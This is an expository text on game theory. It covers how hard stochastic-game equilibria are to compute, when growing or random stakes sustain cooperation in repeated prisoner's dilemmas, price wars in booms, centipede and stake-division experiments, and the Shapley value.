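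The L shape matters because two players at Top-Left can end the game only if both change their choices. If each does so rarely, they will try many times before both change in the same round, which gives the other players time to check that they are trying as often as they should. Solan and Vieille build the whole strategy by starting with the highest conceivable continuation payoff for everyone and working backwards through a series of one-shot games until play is almost certain to have ended. Their theorem does not cover the three-player quitting game, because that game continues only if everyone waits, and a single combination of choices counts as a rectangle.

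According to Neyman's *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026), it was still unknown whether every game with three or more players and finitely many states and choices has an approximate equilibrium. Every such game does have one if a mediator can send each player private recommendations during play, and in that equilibrium the players follow them. Neyman also proves that such equilibria can vary smoothly with the players' time preferences, so a small error in estimating a discount factor has only a small effect on payoffs. This matters when the game is part of a larger one, because its payoffs then serve as continuation values in earlier rounds.

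### How hard it is to find a stationary equilibrium

Deng and colleagues prove that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium of a discounted game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known algorithm that is fast in every case. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a single two-player payoff table is among the hardest problems in the class. A stochastic game with one state and a discount factor of 0 is such a table, so solving stochastic games is at least as hard.

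The new part of the result is that they are not fundamentally harder. Deng and colleagues prove this with a rule for adjusting strategies. Let the gain from a choice be the amount by which it beats the player's current strategy in the one-shot game, or 0 if it does not. The rule changes the probability p of each choice to

(p + gain from this choice) / (1 + sum of the gains from all choices).

For example, if both players always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting gains 1, so the rule raises the probability of defecting from 0 to 1/2. The rule leaves the probabilities unchanged exactly when no choice offers a gain, which means the strategies are an equilibrium. The rule is continuous, and finding an approximate fixed point of such a rule is a known PPAD problem. Applying the rule repeatedly may not lead to an equilibrium.

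Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one. With the strategies fixed, one can solve a system of linear equations for the continuation values, then check whether any player has a better choice in any state. In a large game, one can therefore try several search methods or starting points, check each result this way, and use the bound ε/(1 − β) to decide whether it is accurate enough. An equilibrium that passes may not be the only one, and the players may not expect it.

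## Testing whether future stakes can sustain cooperation

In the last section, two players could cooperate forever in a prisoner's dilemma because both planned to stop cooperating for good once either defected. That threat works only if enough is at stake in later rounds. Suppose the players repeat the following game, with every payoff multiplied by the current stake.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
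|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Comparing the gain now with the loss later

Suppose both players again use this plan, which we can call the grim plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), John Nash described it in the early 1950s and noted that it is an equilibrium when the number of rounds is indefinite.

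At stake s, a player who defects gets 5s instead of 3s, so she gains 2s. In every later round she gets 1 per unit of stake instead of 3. After discounting and allowing for the chance that the game stops, the average stake is ms in the next round, m²s in the round after that, and so on. Her expected loss is therefore

2s(m + m² + m³ + …) = 2s × m/(1 − m).

The gain and the loss are both proportional to s, so the test gives the same answer at every stake. Defecting does not pay if m/(1 − m) is at least 1, which means that m must be at least 1/2. If T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, the general condition is

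m ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

*Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options* (Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda, 2009) gives this condition for a constant stake, where m is the discount factor. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) reaches the same threshold in an evolutionary model, where higher-earning strategies spread through a population.

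Suppose the players do not discount and the game continues with probability 0.4 after each round. If the stake stays the same, m is 0.4. A defector gains 2 and loses 1.33 on average, so mutual cooperation fails. If the stake grows by 50% each round, m is 0.6. The defector's expected loss rises to 3, and cooperation holds. Growth of 25% would be just enough. The game still lasts 1.67 rounds on average, so much of the threat comes from the few games that last long enough for the stake to become large.

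A harsher punishment would not help when m is below 1/2, because no threat is worse than permanent mutual defection. If m is 1 or more, the expected totals are infinite, so the players need another way to compare them.

The players must also expect the growth to continue. Suppose the stake grows by half each round until it reaches 100 coins and then stays there. At 100 coins m is back to 0.4, so both players defect. In the round before, they have no later cooperation to lose, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument assumes that mutual defection is the only alternative to mutual cooperation.

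### Reducing the game to two plans

If each player can choose only between the grim plan and always defecting, the whole game fits in one table. The entries below are player 1's expected totals when the current stake is 1.

| Player 1's plan | Player 2's plan | m = 0.4 | m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | Grim | 5 | 7.5 |
| Grim | Always defect | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | Grim | 5.67 | 6.5 |
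| Always defect | Always defect | 1.67 | 2.5 |

For example, when m is 0.6, a player who always defects against the grim plan gets 5 in the first round and 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1.5 after that.

At m = 0.4, always defecting is better whatever the other player does, so the choice between plans is still a prisoner's dilemma. At m = 0.6, a player does better by matching the other's plan, whether that is the grim plan or always defecting, which makes the game a stag hunt. The name comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, uses the same two plans with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a 0.6 chance of another round. He concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into a problem of trust rather than solving it.

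Both equilibria of the table at m = 0.6 are also equilibria of the full game. Against the grim plan, a player only has to decide whether and when to defect for the first time. She faces the same comparison in every round, so if defecting does not raise her payoff now, it won't in any later round either. Against a player who always defects, always defecting is a best response.

The table leaves out every equilibrium that uses other plans. At m = 0.4, the players can do better than the table's 1.67 each by taking turns defecting, as in the last section, under the same threat of permanent defection. The player who defects first then expects 5.95 and the other expects 2.38. Even the player whose turn it is to cooperate does better by cooperating than by defecting, because she gives up only 1 now for 5 in the next round. This arrangement works whenever m is at least 1/4.

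Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda give conditions under which mutual cooperation is the easiest pattern to sustain. One condition is that a player gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. Here the gain is 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator, so the condition fails.

### How much trust cooperation requires

A player who is unsure which plan the other will use can calculate how likely the grim plan must be to make it worth using herself. If she uses it and the other player always defects, she loses 1 compared with defecting from the start. If the other player uses it too, she gains 2m/(1 − m) − 2. The grim plan is therefore worthwhile if the other player uses it with probability at least

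p = (1 − m)/(3m − 1).

| Growth factor m | Required probability p |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |

At m = 0.5, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player should attempt it only if certain that the other player will too. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced this measure, p, in 2011, and *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives a formula for it with general payoffs. If successful plans spread through a population, p is also the share of players who must start with the grim plan for it to take over.

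Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, use a similar comparison to measure how risky cooperation is. Cooperation stops being the riskier choice when p falls to 1/2. If S is the payoff for cooperating alone, this happens at

m = (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for risk is exactly 0.6, so neither plan is riskier in the example with growing stakes. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives the same threshold from axioms. It is always stricter than the usual condition because it also depends on what a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects. If cooperating alone paid −3 instead of 0, mutual cooperation would still be an equilibrium whenever m is at least 1/2, but the threshold for risk would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

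The threshold matters when players sometimes change plans by accident. Skyrms reports that if such changes are rare and players meet at random, a population playing a stag hunt spends almost all its time in the less risky equilibrium, even if everyone would be better off in the other one.

Blonski and Spagnolo also predict that players can be more forgiving when cooperation is less risky. Suppose a player responds to a defection by defecting for three rounds and then cooperates again. At m = 0.75, this plan does at least as well as always defecting if the other player uses it with probability at least 0.41. At m = 0.6, the required probability is 0.74. Forgiveness reduces the punishment and gives a player who always defects a new chance to exploit the other every four rounds.

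### The argument that most dilemmas are stag hunts

Abram Demski argues in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* that people too readily see a prisoner's dilemma in situations where cooperation could be an equilibrium. Many such situations are repeated. In others, people have reputations to protect, can sign enforceable contracts, or know much about how the others think. Each of these conditions can make cooperation the best response to cooperation.

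But Demski argues that there are usually many ways to cooperate, not just one as the stag hunt suggests. In the game above, player 1 might insist on defecting in every third round while player 2 always cooperates. In the long run, player 1 then averages 3.67 per unit of stake and player 2 averages 2, which is still better for both than mutual defection. If the players are patient enough, the threat of permanent defection can enforce either this pattern or an equal one. The players then face a choice like the one between A and B in Ana and Ben's game, where both want to agree but each prefers a different agreement. If they demand incompatible terms and each threatens permanent defection unless the other accepts, they end up defecting for ever.

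A reader tested the argument on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma and thought it fitted climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race well. In the reader's view, it did not fit an athlete's choice about doping, but it did fit negotiations to create an anti-doping authority. The reader judged advertising by rival firms to be closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because the law limits what competitors may say to each other. One person's view of five cases is weak evidence for a claim about most dilemmas. Repetition alone does not ensure mutual cooperation, which fails at m = 0.4 however well the players communicate.

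### When the stake varies at random

So far, a high stake in one round has meant high stakes in later rounds. Now suppose the stake in each round is 1 or 9 with equal probability, regardless of earlier stakes. The players learn the stake before they choose, and the discount factor is 0.6.

A player who defects gains 2 per unit of the current stake but loses 2 per unit of every later stake at which the players would have cooperated. So cooperation holds at a given stake if that stake is no larger than the discounted total of those later stakes. If the players plan to cooperate in every round, the average later stake is 5 and the discounted total is 0.6/0.4 × 5 = 7.5. Cooperation would therefore hold if the stake were always 5, but it fails when the stake is 9.

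The players might agree to cooperate only when the stake is 1. Then only half the later rounds count, each at a stake of 1, so the discounted total is 0.6/0.4 × 1/2 = 0.75. This is less than the current stake of 1, so the smaller agreement fails as well. It requires more patience than the larger one, a discount factor of 0.667 instead of 0.643, because it excludes the rounds that make future cooperation valuable.

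If a stake of 9 came up only once in ten rounds, the smaller agreement would work. The players could cooperate in ordinary rounds and defect when the stake was 9, because the discounted total would be 0.6/0.4 × 0.9 = 1.35.

When both stakes are equally likely, the players can still do better than always defecting. They can both cooperate when the stake is 1 and, when it is 9, toss a coin to decide who cooperates and who defects. Each then averages 12.75 per round, compared with 15 if they could always cooperate and 5 if they always defected. The player chosen to cooperate could gain 9 by defecting but would lose 11.625 later, so that player has no incentive to break the arrangement.

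High stakes threaten cooperation less if they tend to last. Suppose each stake carries over to the next round with probability 0.8. When the stake is 9, the discounted total of later stakes is 9.75, so the players can cooperate in every round.

Random payoffs do not always make cooperation harder to sustain. In *Cooperation in a repeated game with random payment function*, Eshel and Weinshall (1988) study players whose game changes at random from one encounter to the next. The result of each encounter affects whether a player can take part in the next. Under plausible assumptions, every equilibrium involves cooperation in some encounters that are prisoner's dilemmas. In the game with stakes of 1 and 9, by contrast, always defecting is an equilibrium. The difference makes sense if a player expects to need a partner later, since a small sacrifice now may keep that partner in the game.

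Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda find another exception when one player can leave. Their payoffs are 9, 7, 1 and 0, and the discount factor is 0.6, which is more than enough for cooperation if nobody can leave. But if player 1 can quit after any round and receive 6 per round elsewhere, she gets 18 by defecting and leaving, and only 17.5 by cooperating forever. If the outside offer is 7.5 or 4.5 with equal probability each time, cooperating until the better offer arrives is worth 18.03. Variation helps because she can wait for a good offer and ignore the bad ones, whereas players who cannot leave have to play every round, including those in which the temptation to defect is greatest.

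### Price wars in booms

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) applies the same reasoning to firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement. The stake is the level of demand, which every firm sees before setting its price. In the basic version, all firms have the same constant cost per item, and a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market. The others then sell at cost forever, so no firm makes any further profit.

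Suppose two firms have a discount factor of 0.6, and each firm's share of the monopoly profit is 1 in a slump and 9 in a boom. Slumps and booms are equally likely. Undercutting doubles a firm's profit for one round, so it gains an extra 1 in a slump or 9 in a boom. If the firms could always keep the monopoly price, each would expect 7.5 in later profits, too little to prevent undercutting in a boom. If they charge the monopoly price only in slumps and compete in booms, their expected later profits fall to 0.75, and cooperation breaks down in slumps too.

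Unlike the players in the dilemma, the firms can choose a price in between. Let x be each firm's profit in a boom. The highest x that removes the temptation equals the expected later profit,

x = 0.6/0.4 × (1 + x)/2,

which gives x = 3. If a boom simply brings nine times as many customers with the same tastes, the monopoly price is the same in booms and slumps. The firms must therefore charge less in a boom. For example, if production costs nothing and demand falls in a straight line from its maximum at a price of 0 to zero at a price of 100, they charge 50 in a slump and about 9 in a boom.

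The prediction depends on how payoffs change with demand. An earlier version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers firms whose cost per item rises with output. Such a firm may not want to serve the whole market after undercutting its rivals. Beyond some level of demand, the temptation to undercut therefore stops growing, and prices can rise again in the strongest booms.

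The prices that firms can sustain also depend on how long they expect a boom to last. Staiger's *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* studies markets that alternate between fast and slow growth. The highest sustainable prices are the same or higher in booms if fast growth tends to follow fast growth, and the same or lower if it tends to follow slow growth. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) studies pricing algorithms and builds on Rotemberg and Saloner's model. It contrasts that model with one by Edward Green and Robert Porter in which firms cannot observe demand. In Green and Porter's model, an unexpectedly low market price triggers a temporary price war, so price wars follow weak demand.

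Rotemberg and Saloner found some historical support for the idea that price wars happen in booms. A railway cartel carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s, and its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, which were also the years with the largest wheat shipments by rail between 1880 and 1886. But low prices attract more freight, so the price wars may have caused the large shipments. Ice on the Great Lakes is a better indicator of demand, since it forced shippers to use the railways whatever the price. The ice lasted longest in 1881 and 1885, but in 1884 it lasted only as long as in 1883, when the cartel held together.

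They also cite Timothy Bresnahan's finding that American car makers priced competitively in the boom year of 1955, but not in 1954 or 1956. In their own data for 1947 to 1981, cement prices tended to fall relative to other prices when the economy grew faster. They acknowledge that other influences, such as production capacity, could explain the cement results.

Steady growth should help firms cooperate just as it helps players in the dilemma, but it may also attract competitors, as *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* points out. With N firms, undercutting multiplies a firm's profit by N for one round, so the monopoly price is sustainable only if m is at least 1 − 1/N. With m = 0.6, two firms can sustain it and three cannot. If two firms expect growth to bring in a third next year and end their cooperation, they have nothing to lose by undercutting each other now.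 The state therefore has to include the number of firms.

### When everyone knows the last round

If everyone knows which round is the last, growing stakes do not help sustain cooperation. Suppose the stake doubles every round for ten rounds. The last stake is 512 times the first, but defecting then puts no later round at risk, so both players defect. Because they will do so whatever happened in the ninth round, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, explain that cooperation fails even if players may make threats they would not want to carry out, because no punishment can give a defector less than he gets from mutual defection.

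Dividing a fixed total stake differently between rounds does not help sustain cooperation either if the players care only about their own payoffs. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) studies such changes in a two-round dilemma with players who also have some taste for cooperation.

Milchtaich and Weiss study players who come to care about each other. In one of their models, each round of mutual cooperation shifts some weight from a player's own payoff to the group's average payoff, and any defection makes everyone selfish again. Suppose the weight on a player's own payoff starts at 1 and halves with every cooperative round. In the game above, a lone defector gets 5, but the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. By the fourth round the weight on her own payoff is 1/8, so she values defecting at 2.81 and cooperating at 3, and she prefers to cooperate whatever the stake.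 At a constant stake, this makes cooperation possible in all four rounds. A three-round game is too short, because she still values defecting at 3.125 in the last round. Players therefore defect in that round and, by backward induction, in the earlier ones.

Cooperation can also survive a known last round if the final game has several equilibria. Milchtaich and Weiss cite a 1985 theorem by Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna about a single game repeated a fixed number of times. If the game has two equilibria and each player's payoff differs between them, two players can sustain almost any average payoffs above what each can secure alone, given enough rounds. They can credibly reward cooperation with one equilibrium and punish defection with another. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply to it.

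A bargaining game can supply the missing equilibria. Suppose the players play the dilemma once at stake 1 and then divide 10 coins. Each asks for an amount and receives it if the two requests add up to no more than 10. Otherwise both get nothing. Any division of the 10 coins is an equilibrium, so the players can agree to ask for 5 each unless exactly one of them defected, in which case the defector will ask for 2 and the other player for 8. Adding these amounts to the dilemma's payoffs gives the following one-shot game.

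| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3 + 5 = 8, 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8, 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Player 1 defects | 5 + 2 = 7, 0 + 8 = 8 | 1 + 5 = 6, 1 + 5 = 6 |

Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does, because a player who cooperates alone receives compensation afterward. The players still have to trust each other to follow the agreement when they bargain.

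The bargaining stake must be large enough compared with the stake in the dilemma. A defector can lose at most half of the sum, and he gains 2 by defecting, so the players need at least 4 coins to divide. If the stake in the dilemma is 10, they need at least 40. The bargaining rules also matter. If one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing, refusing a positive offer means giving up coins. A defector who makes the proposal may therefore doubt that the other player would refuse it.

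## What people do when stakes change between rounds

To use the reduction, one has to know what the players want and what they expect each other to do later. Experimenters can set the money payoffs, but not the players' aims or expectations. So when people depart from the calculated play, the method may be wrong, or researchers may have put the wrong aims and expectations into it.

### A growing pile of money

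*Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) introduced the centipede game, in which two players take turns and the player to move can either stop the game or pass. In Rosenthal's version, a player who passes loses 1 if the other player stops at the next move, but ends up at least 2 better off if the other player passes too. A player who passes on the last move always loses 1. By backward induction, the last player should stop, so the player before should too, and so on back to the first move. The game should therefore end at once, although both players would gain a lot by passing.

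Rosenthal doubted that real players could be so sure of each other's later moves, and proposed treating those moves like chance events. For example, he supposed that each player makes the better choice with probability 0.5 plus 0.4 times its payoff advantage, up to a maximum of 1. The last player then stops with probability 0.9. The player before loses 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average by passing, so stops with probability 0.78. Repeating the calculation for each earlier move gives the following probabilities.

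| Move, counting from the end | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|
| Last | 0.90 |
| 2nd | 0.78 |
| 3rd | 0.64 |
| 4th | 0.50 |
| 5th | 0.32 |
| 6th | 0.08 |
| 7th | 0 |

A small doubt about the last move is enough to make players pass with certainty early in the game. Each step still adds a continuation value to the current choice, as in the reduction, and only the beliefs about later moves differ.

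McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first experiment in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Their subjects, 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College, played for cash against a new opponent in each game. In the four-move version, the two amounts at stake doubled with every pass. The last column below gives the share of players reaching each move who stopped there.

| Move | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Stopped |
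|---|---|---|---|
| 1: player 1 stops | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% |
| 2: player 2 stops | $0.20 | $0.80 | 38% |
| 3: player 1 stops | $1.60 | $0.40 | 65% |
| 4: player 2 stops | $0.80 | $3.20 | 75% |
| Nobody stops | $6.40 | $1.60 | |

According to Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), only one of the 138 students took the money at every opportunity, and nine never took it. One student left with $75 after less than an hour.

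The prediction failed badly, but the reduction gives a quite different result using the observed rates of stopping. At move 3, player 1 can take $1.60, but passing is worth 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 6.40 = $2.20 on average. At move 2, player 2 can take $0.80, but passing is worth $1.38. At move 1, player 1 can take $0.40, but passing is worth $1.44. A player who cared only about money should therefore have passed at each of the first three moves, and the students who stopped at the second or third gave up money on average.

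### Altruism or error?

A quarter of the players who reached the last move passed, giving up half of the $3.20 they could have taken. McKelvey and Palfrey explained this by proposing that a few players are altruists who always pass, and that selfish players take advantage of their passing.

A small share of altruists is enough to make passing worthwhile for selfish players. A player who passes and plans to stop at her next turn gets half of what she could take now if the other player stops first, and four times as much if he passes. Passing earns her more on average if he passes with probability above 1/7. Because all the amounts double together, this threshold is the same at every stake. If more than one player in seven is an altruist, selfish players should pass until the last move. If there are fewer, selfish players should sometimes pass to look like altruists, and even one altruist in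 49 is enough to justify passing at the first move. With 5% altruists, the equilibrium chances of stopping at the four moves are 0, 65%, 86% and 86%. McKelvey and Palfrey's full model also allowed for random errors and fitted the data well.

Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey then tested the explanation with a pile that did not grow. The two players started with equal shares, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller share to the larger one. An altruist has no reason to pass in this game, since passing adds no money and only makes the division less equal. More than half of the games still continued past the first move, but the games ended sooner than those with a growing pile.

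The three researchers concluded that errors could explain the results of both experiments even if no players were altruists. In their model, which they called quantal response equilibrium, people are less likely to make a mistake the more it would lose them, and everyone takes the mistakes of others into account. This is close to Rosenthal's idea. The second experiment shows that players pass even when generosity gives them no reason to, though it does not prove that nobody in the first was generous.

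### Chess players

If people keep playing because they can't reason backwards, or don't trust others to do so, expert chess players should stop sooner. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped at the first move, as did every Grandmaster. The working paper of the same name reports that, in the laboratory, games between students and chess players ended at the first move ten times as often as games between students. The students had the same payoffs and presumably the same skill in both cases, so they probably changed their play because they expected chess players to stop.

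*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) reports almost the opposite result. The researchers recruited 206 players at two American chess tournaments in 2008 for a six-move game. The first player could stop immediately, taking $4 and leaving $1 for the opponent, and the amounts rose to $256 and $64 if nobody stopped. Only 3.9% of the games ended at the first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped there.

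The same people also played a game that tests backward reasoning more directly. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the opponent must then leave it between 91 and 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. The winner takes everything, which leaves no room for generosity, and the winning strategy works whatever the opponent does.

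Nearly 60% of the chess players solved this game, but none of those who played it perfectly stopped at the first move of the centipede game. Evidently, they did not pass because they were unable to reason backwards. Levitt and colleagues' results therefore count against the assumptions about players' aims and beliefs, not against backward induction as a method.

It is less clear why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew they faced other chess players, whereas Levitt and colleagues told theirs only that the opponent was in another room. Most of them probably guessed that the opponent was another chess player, but they may have been less sure what to expect.

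Experience also affects when players stop. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the original design, with ten rounds of each version, and found that play moved towards immediate stopping somewhat faster.

### Choosing a plan instead of a move

Alternatively, people may think only a few steps ahead. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a model in which the least sophisticated players choose at random and everyone else plays a best response to a mix of less sophisticated players.

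The model predicts that players will stop later when the game is reduced to a one-shot table, where each player chooses a plan in advance, than when they decide turn by turn. In a six-move game, each player has up to three turns. A random player who decides turn by turn stops at her first turn with probability 1/2. If she instead picks at random among four plans (stop at her first, second or third turn, or never), she plans to stop at her first turn with probability only 1/4. More sophisticated players know that random players stop later in the one-shot version, so they wait longer too. Standard theory predicts no difference, because the game should end at the first move in both versions.

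Hu and colleagues had 192 people at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine play six such games in both versions. Participants earned $26.36 on average. Games ended at move 4.00 on average when players chose one of the four plans, and at move 3.86 when they decided turn by turn. In a third version, players again decided in advance but marked "stop" or "continue" separately for each of their turns, so a player choosing at random was again equally likely to stop or continue at each turn. These games also ended at move 3.86 on average.

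The effect is small but statistically significant. The model predicted the effect's size less well, since the three games chosen to produce large effects did not produce larger ones than the other three. A version of the model that combined limited reasoning with costly errors fitted best. So a table of complete plans, like the two-plan table for the repeated dilemma, may have the same equilibria as the original game but fail to predict what people do when they decide round by round.

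### Dividing the stake between two rounds

In a two-round prisoner's dilemma, how the stake is divided between the rounds should make no difference to selfish players. Andreoni and Samuelson tested whether it affects how real people play. In each round, each player could either pull x points towards herself or push 3x points to the other player. Both got 3x if they both pushed and x if they both pulled. The value of x could differ between the rounds, but the two values always added up to 10.

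The theory assumes that each person has a threshold for how likely the other player must be to cooperate before they are willing to cooperate too. Some people have thresholds below 0 and always want to cooperate, while others have thresholds above 1 and never do. In the example, thresholds are spread evenly from −1/2 to 3/2. In a single round, half of the players cooperate, because half have a threshold below 1/2.

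With two rounds, cooperating in the first also signals a low threshold, which makes the other player more willing to cooperate in the second. Moving part of the stake to the second round reduces what a player risks by sending this signal and increases the value of later cooperation. In the example, the fraction of players who cooperate in the first round rises from 1/2 to 3/4 as the second round's share of the stake rises from 0 to 2/3. Up to a share of 2/3, two players who both cooperated in the first round cooperate again in the second. Above 2/3, some players cooperate in the first round only so that they can defect when more is at stake, and total earnings eventually fall.

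Andreoni and Samuelson had 110 University of Wisconsin students each play 20 games against different partners. The computer chose the division of the stake at random for each pair. Each point was worth 2 cents in some sessions, which also paid a $5 attendance fee, and 6 cents in the others. Students earned between $7 and $24.

| Share of stake in round 2 | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 2 | Points earned by both players |
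|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | no stake | 25.4 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| 1 | no stake | 10% | 24.2 |

A curve fitted to the earnings is highest when 65% of the stake is in the second round. In the last ten games, after the students had gained experience, it was highest at 68%. Starting small therefore helped, but even with the best division, pairs earned far less than the 60 points available from full cooperation. When both rounds had a stake and both players cooperated in the first, they both cooperated again in only 26 of 232 games.

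First-round cooperation rose gradually with the division of the stake, which fits better with people's tastes for cooperation varying widely than with the other explanations. A few players who cooperate first and then copy their partner, with selfish players imitating them, could also make cooperation depend on the division, but it should then jump at one particular division. Selfish players who expected everyone else to be selfish would not have responded to the division at all.

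People cooperated more when less was at stake, contrary to one of the theory's assumptions. The theory assumed that every feeling about cooperation grows in proportion to the money, so that the stake alone would not change anyone's behaviour in a single round. But when the second round had only a tenth of the stake, 38% of players cooperated in it, even though few had cooperated in the first round. If people behave this way, V(s) = s V(1) fails. Working backwards is still valid, but the stake no longer factors out of the calculation, so the one-shot game needs a separate table for each stake.

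### When players choose the division themselves

In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson let the players choose the first-round stake. Each player in a pair proposed one, and the computer picked one of the two proposals at random. Two groups of 22 students played 20 games each, and a third group of 22 played 40. The best division was nearly the same as before, with about 66% of the total stake in the second round.

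In the first six games of the two shorter sessions, 61% of players proposed on average to put more than half of the stake in the first round, and 36% proposed to put less than half there. By the last six games, 36% proposed more than half and 54% proposed less. In the longer session, the share of players who proposed less than half rose from 45% to 64%. The average share of the stake proposed for the second round also rose, from 46% to 56% in the shorter sessions and from 50% to 62% in the longer one.

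*Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), an earlier version of the study, concluded that players could find and choose the best division. The published version says only that players moved towards it. This fits these numbers better, because more than a third of the players in the longer session were still not starting small at the end.

Players also earned more when they chose the division themselves. In the last ten games of the shorter sessions, they earned about 10% more than players in the original experiment, partly because they chose better divisions. But even when 40% to 60% of the stake was in the second round, they earned about 19% more than players given similar divisions by the computer.

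The likely reason is that a proposal reveals something about the person who makes it. A player who proposed one fairly even division and saw the computer use another knew that her partner had also wanted a fairly even division. Such players were more likely to cooperate in the first round of the later games. Alternatively, cooperative people may tend to choose even divisions, in which case the same divisions would help less if someone imposed them. Either way, a model of the game needs to include the proposals in the state, because they change what players expect from each other.

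### Dilemmas with no known last round

In 2011, Dal Bó and Fréchette tested their risk measure p on 266 students at New York University, using dilemmas that may go on indefinitely. The measure is how likely the other player must be to use the grim plan for it to be worth using. Defecting alone paid 50 points, cooperating alone paid 12 and mutual defection paid 25. They varied the payoff for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round, which gives these values of p.

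| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Chance of another round 1/2 | Chance of another round 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | not an equilibrium | 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 48 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The students played many of these games with changing partners. Where mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium, it became rare as they gained experience. Cooperation also stayed low in the two cases where it was an equilibrium but p was above 1/2. When p was below 1/2, cooperation did not always spread, and it reached very high levels only in the most favourable case, with p = 0.16. In a later survey that pooled data from many such experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette again found that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium, but that most people cooperate only when it is worthwhile even if they have considerable doubts about their partner.

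These results support using the reduction to test whether cooperation can last. They also show that passing the test is not enough to predict cooperation, because a player's choice depends on which equilibrium she expects others to play.

The stakes in these experiments were constant, so the results do not show whether a growing stake can replace a higher chance of continuing. If people cooperate less when more is at stake, as in Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment, a growing stake may encourage cooperation less than the growth factor suggests.

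Other evidence is more favourable to growing stakes. Andreoni and colleagues cite 2016 experiments by Kamijo, Ozono and Shimizu in which increasing stakes helped people coordinate and contribute to a common fund. They also cite a 2006 experiment by Weber, who found that people coordinated better in groups that began small and grew slowly. Weber increased the number of players rather than the payoffs, so newcomers could join a group that already knew how to cooperate.

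## Calculating what each coalition is worth

When players can sign binding agreements and pay each other, they don't need the threat of future defection to keep them cooperating. They can choose the play that earns the most in total and divide the proceeds. The difficulty is deciding how much each player should get, which depends on what every group of players could earn on its own.

### Coalition worth and the Shapley value

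A coalition S is any group of players, from a single player to all of them. Its worth, v(S), is the largest total payoff its members can guarantee by acting together, even if everyone else acts together to keep that total down.

To turn these worths into shares, imagine that the players arrive one at a time in random order. Each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the worth of the group already there. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all n! possible orders,

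φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)],

where Pᵢ is the set of players who arrive before player i. Shapley proved in 1953 that no other division meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable players must get the same, a player who adds nothing to any coalition must get nothing, and when two separate games are added together, the shares must add up too.

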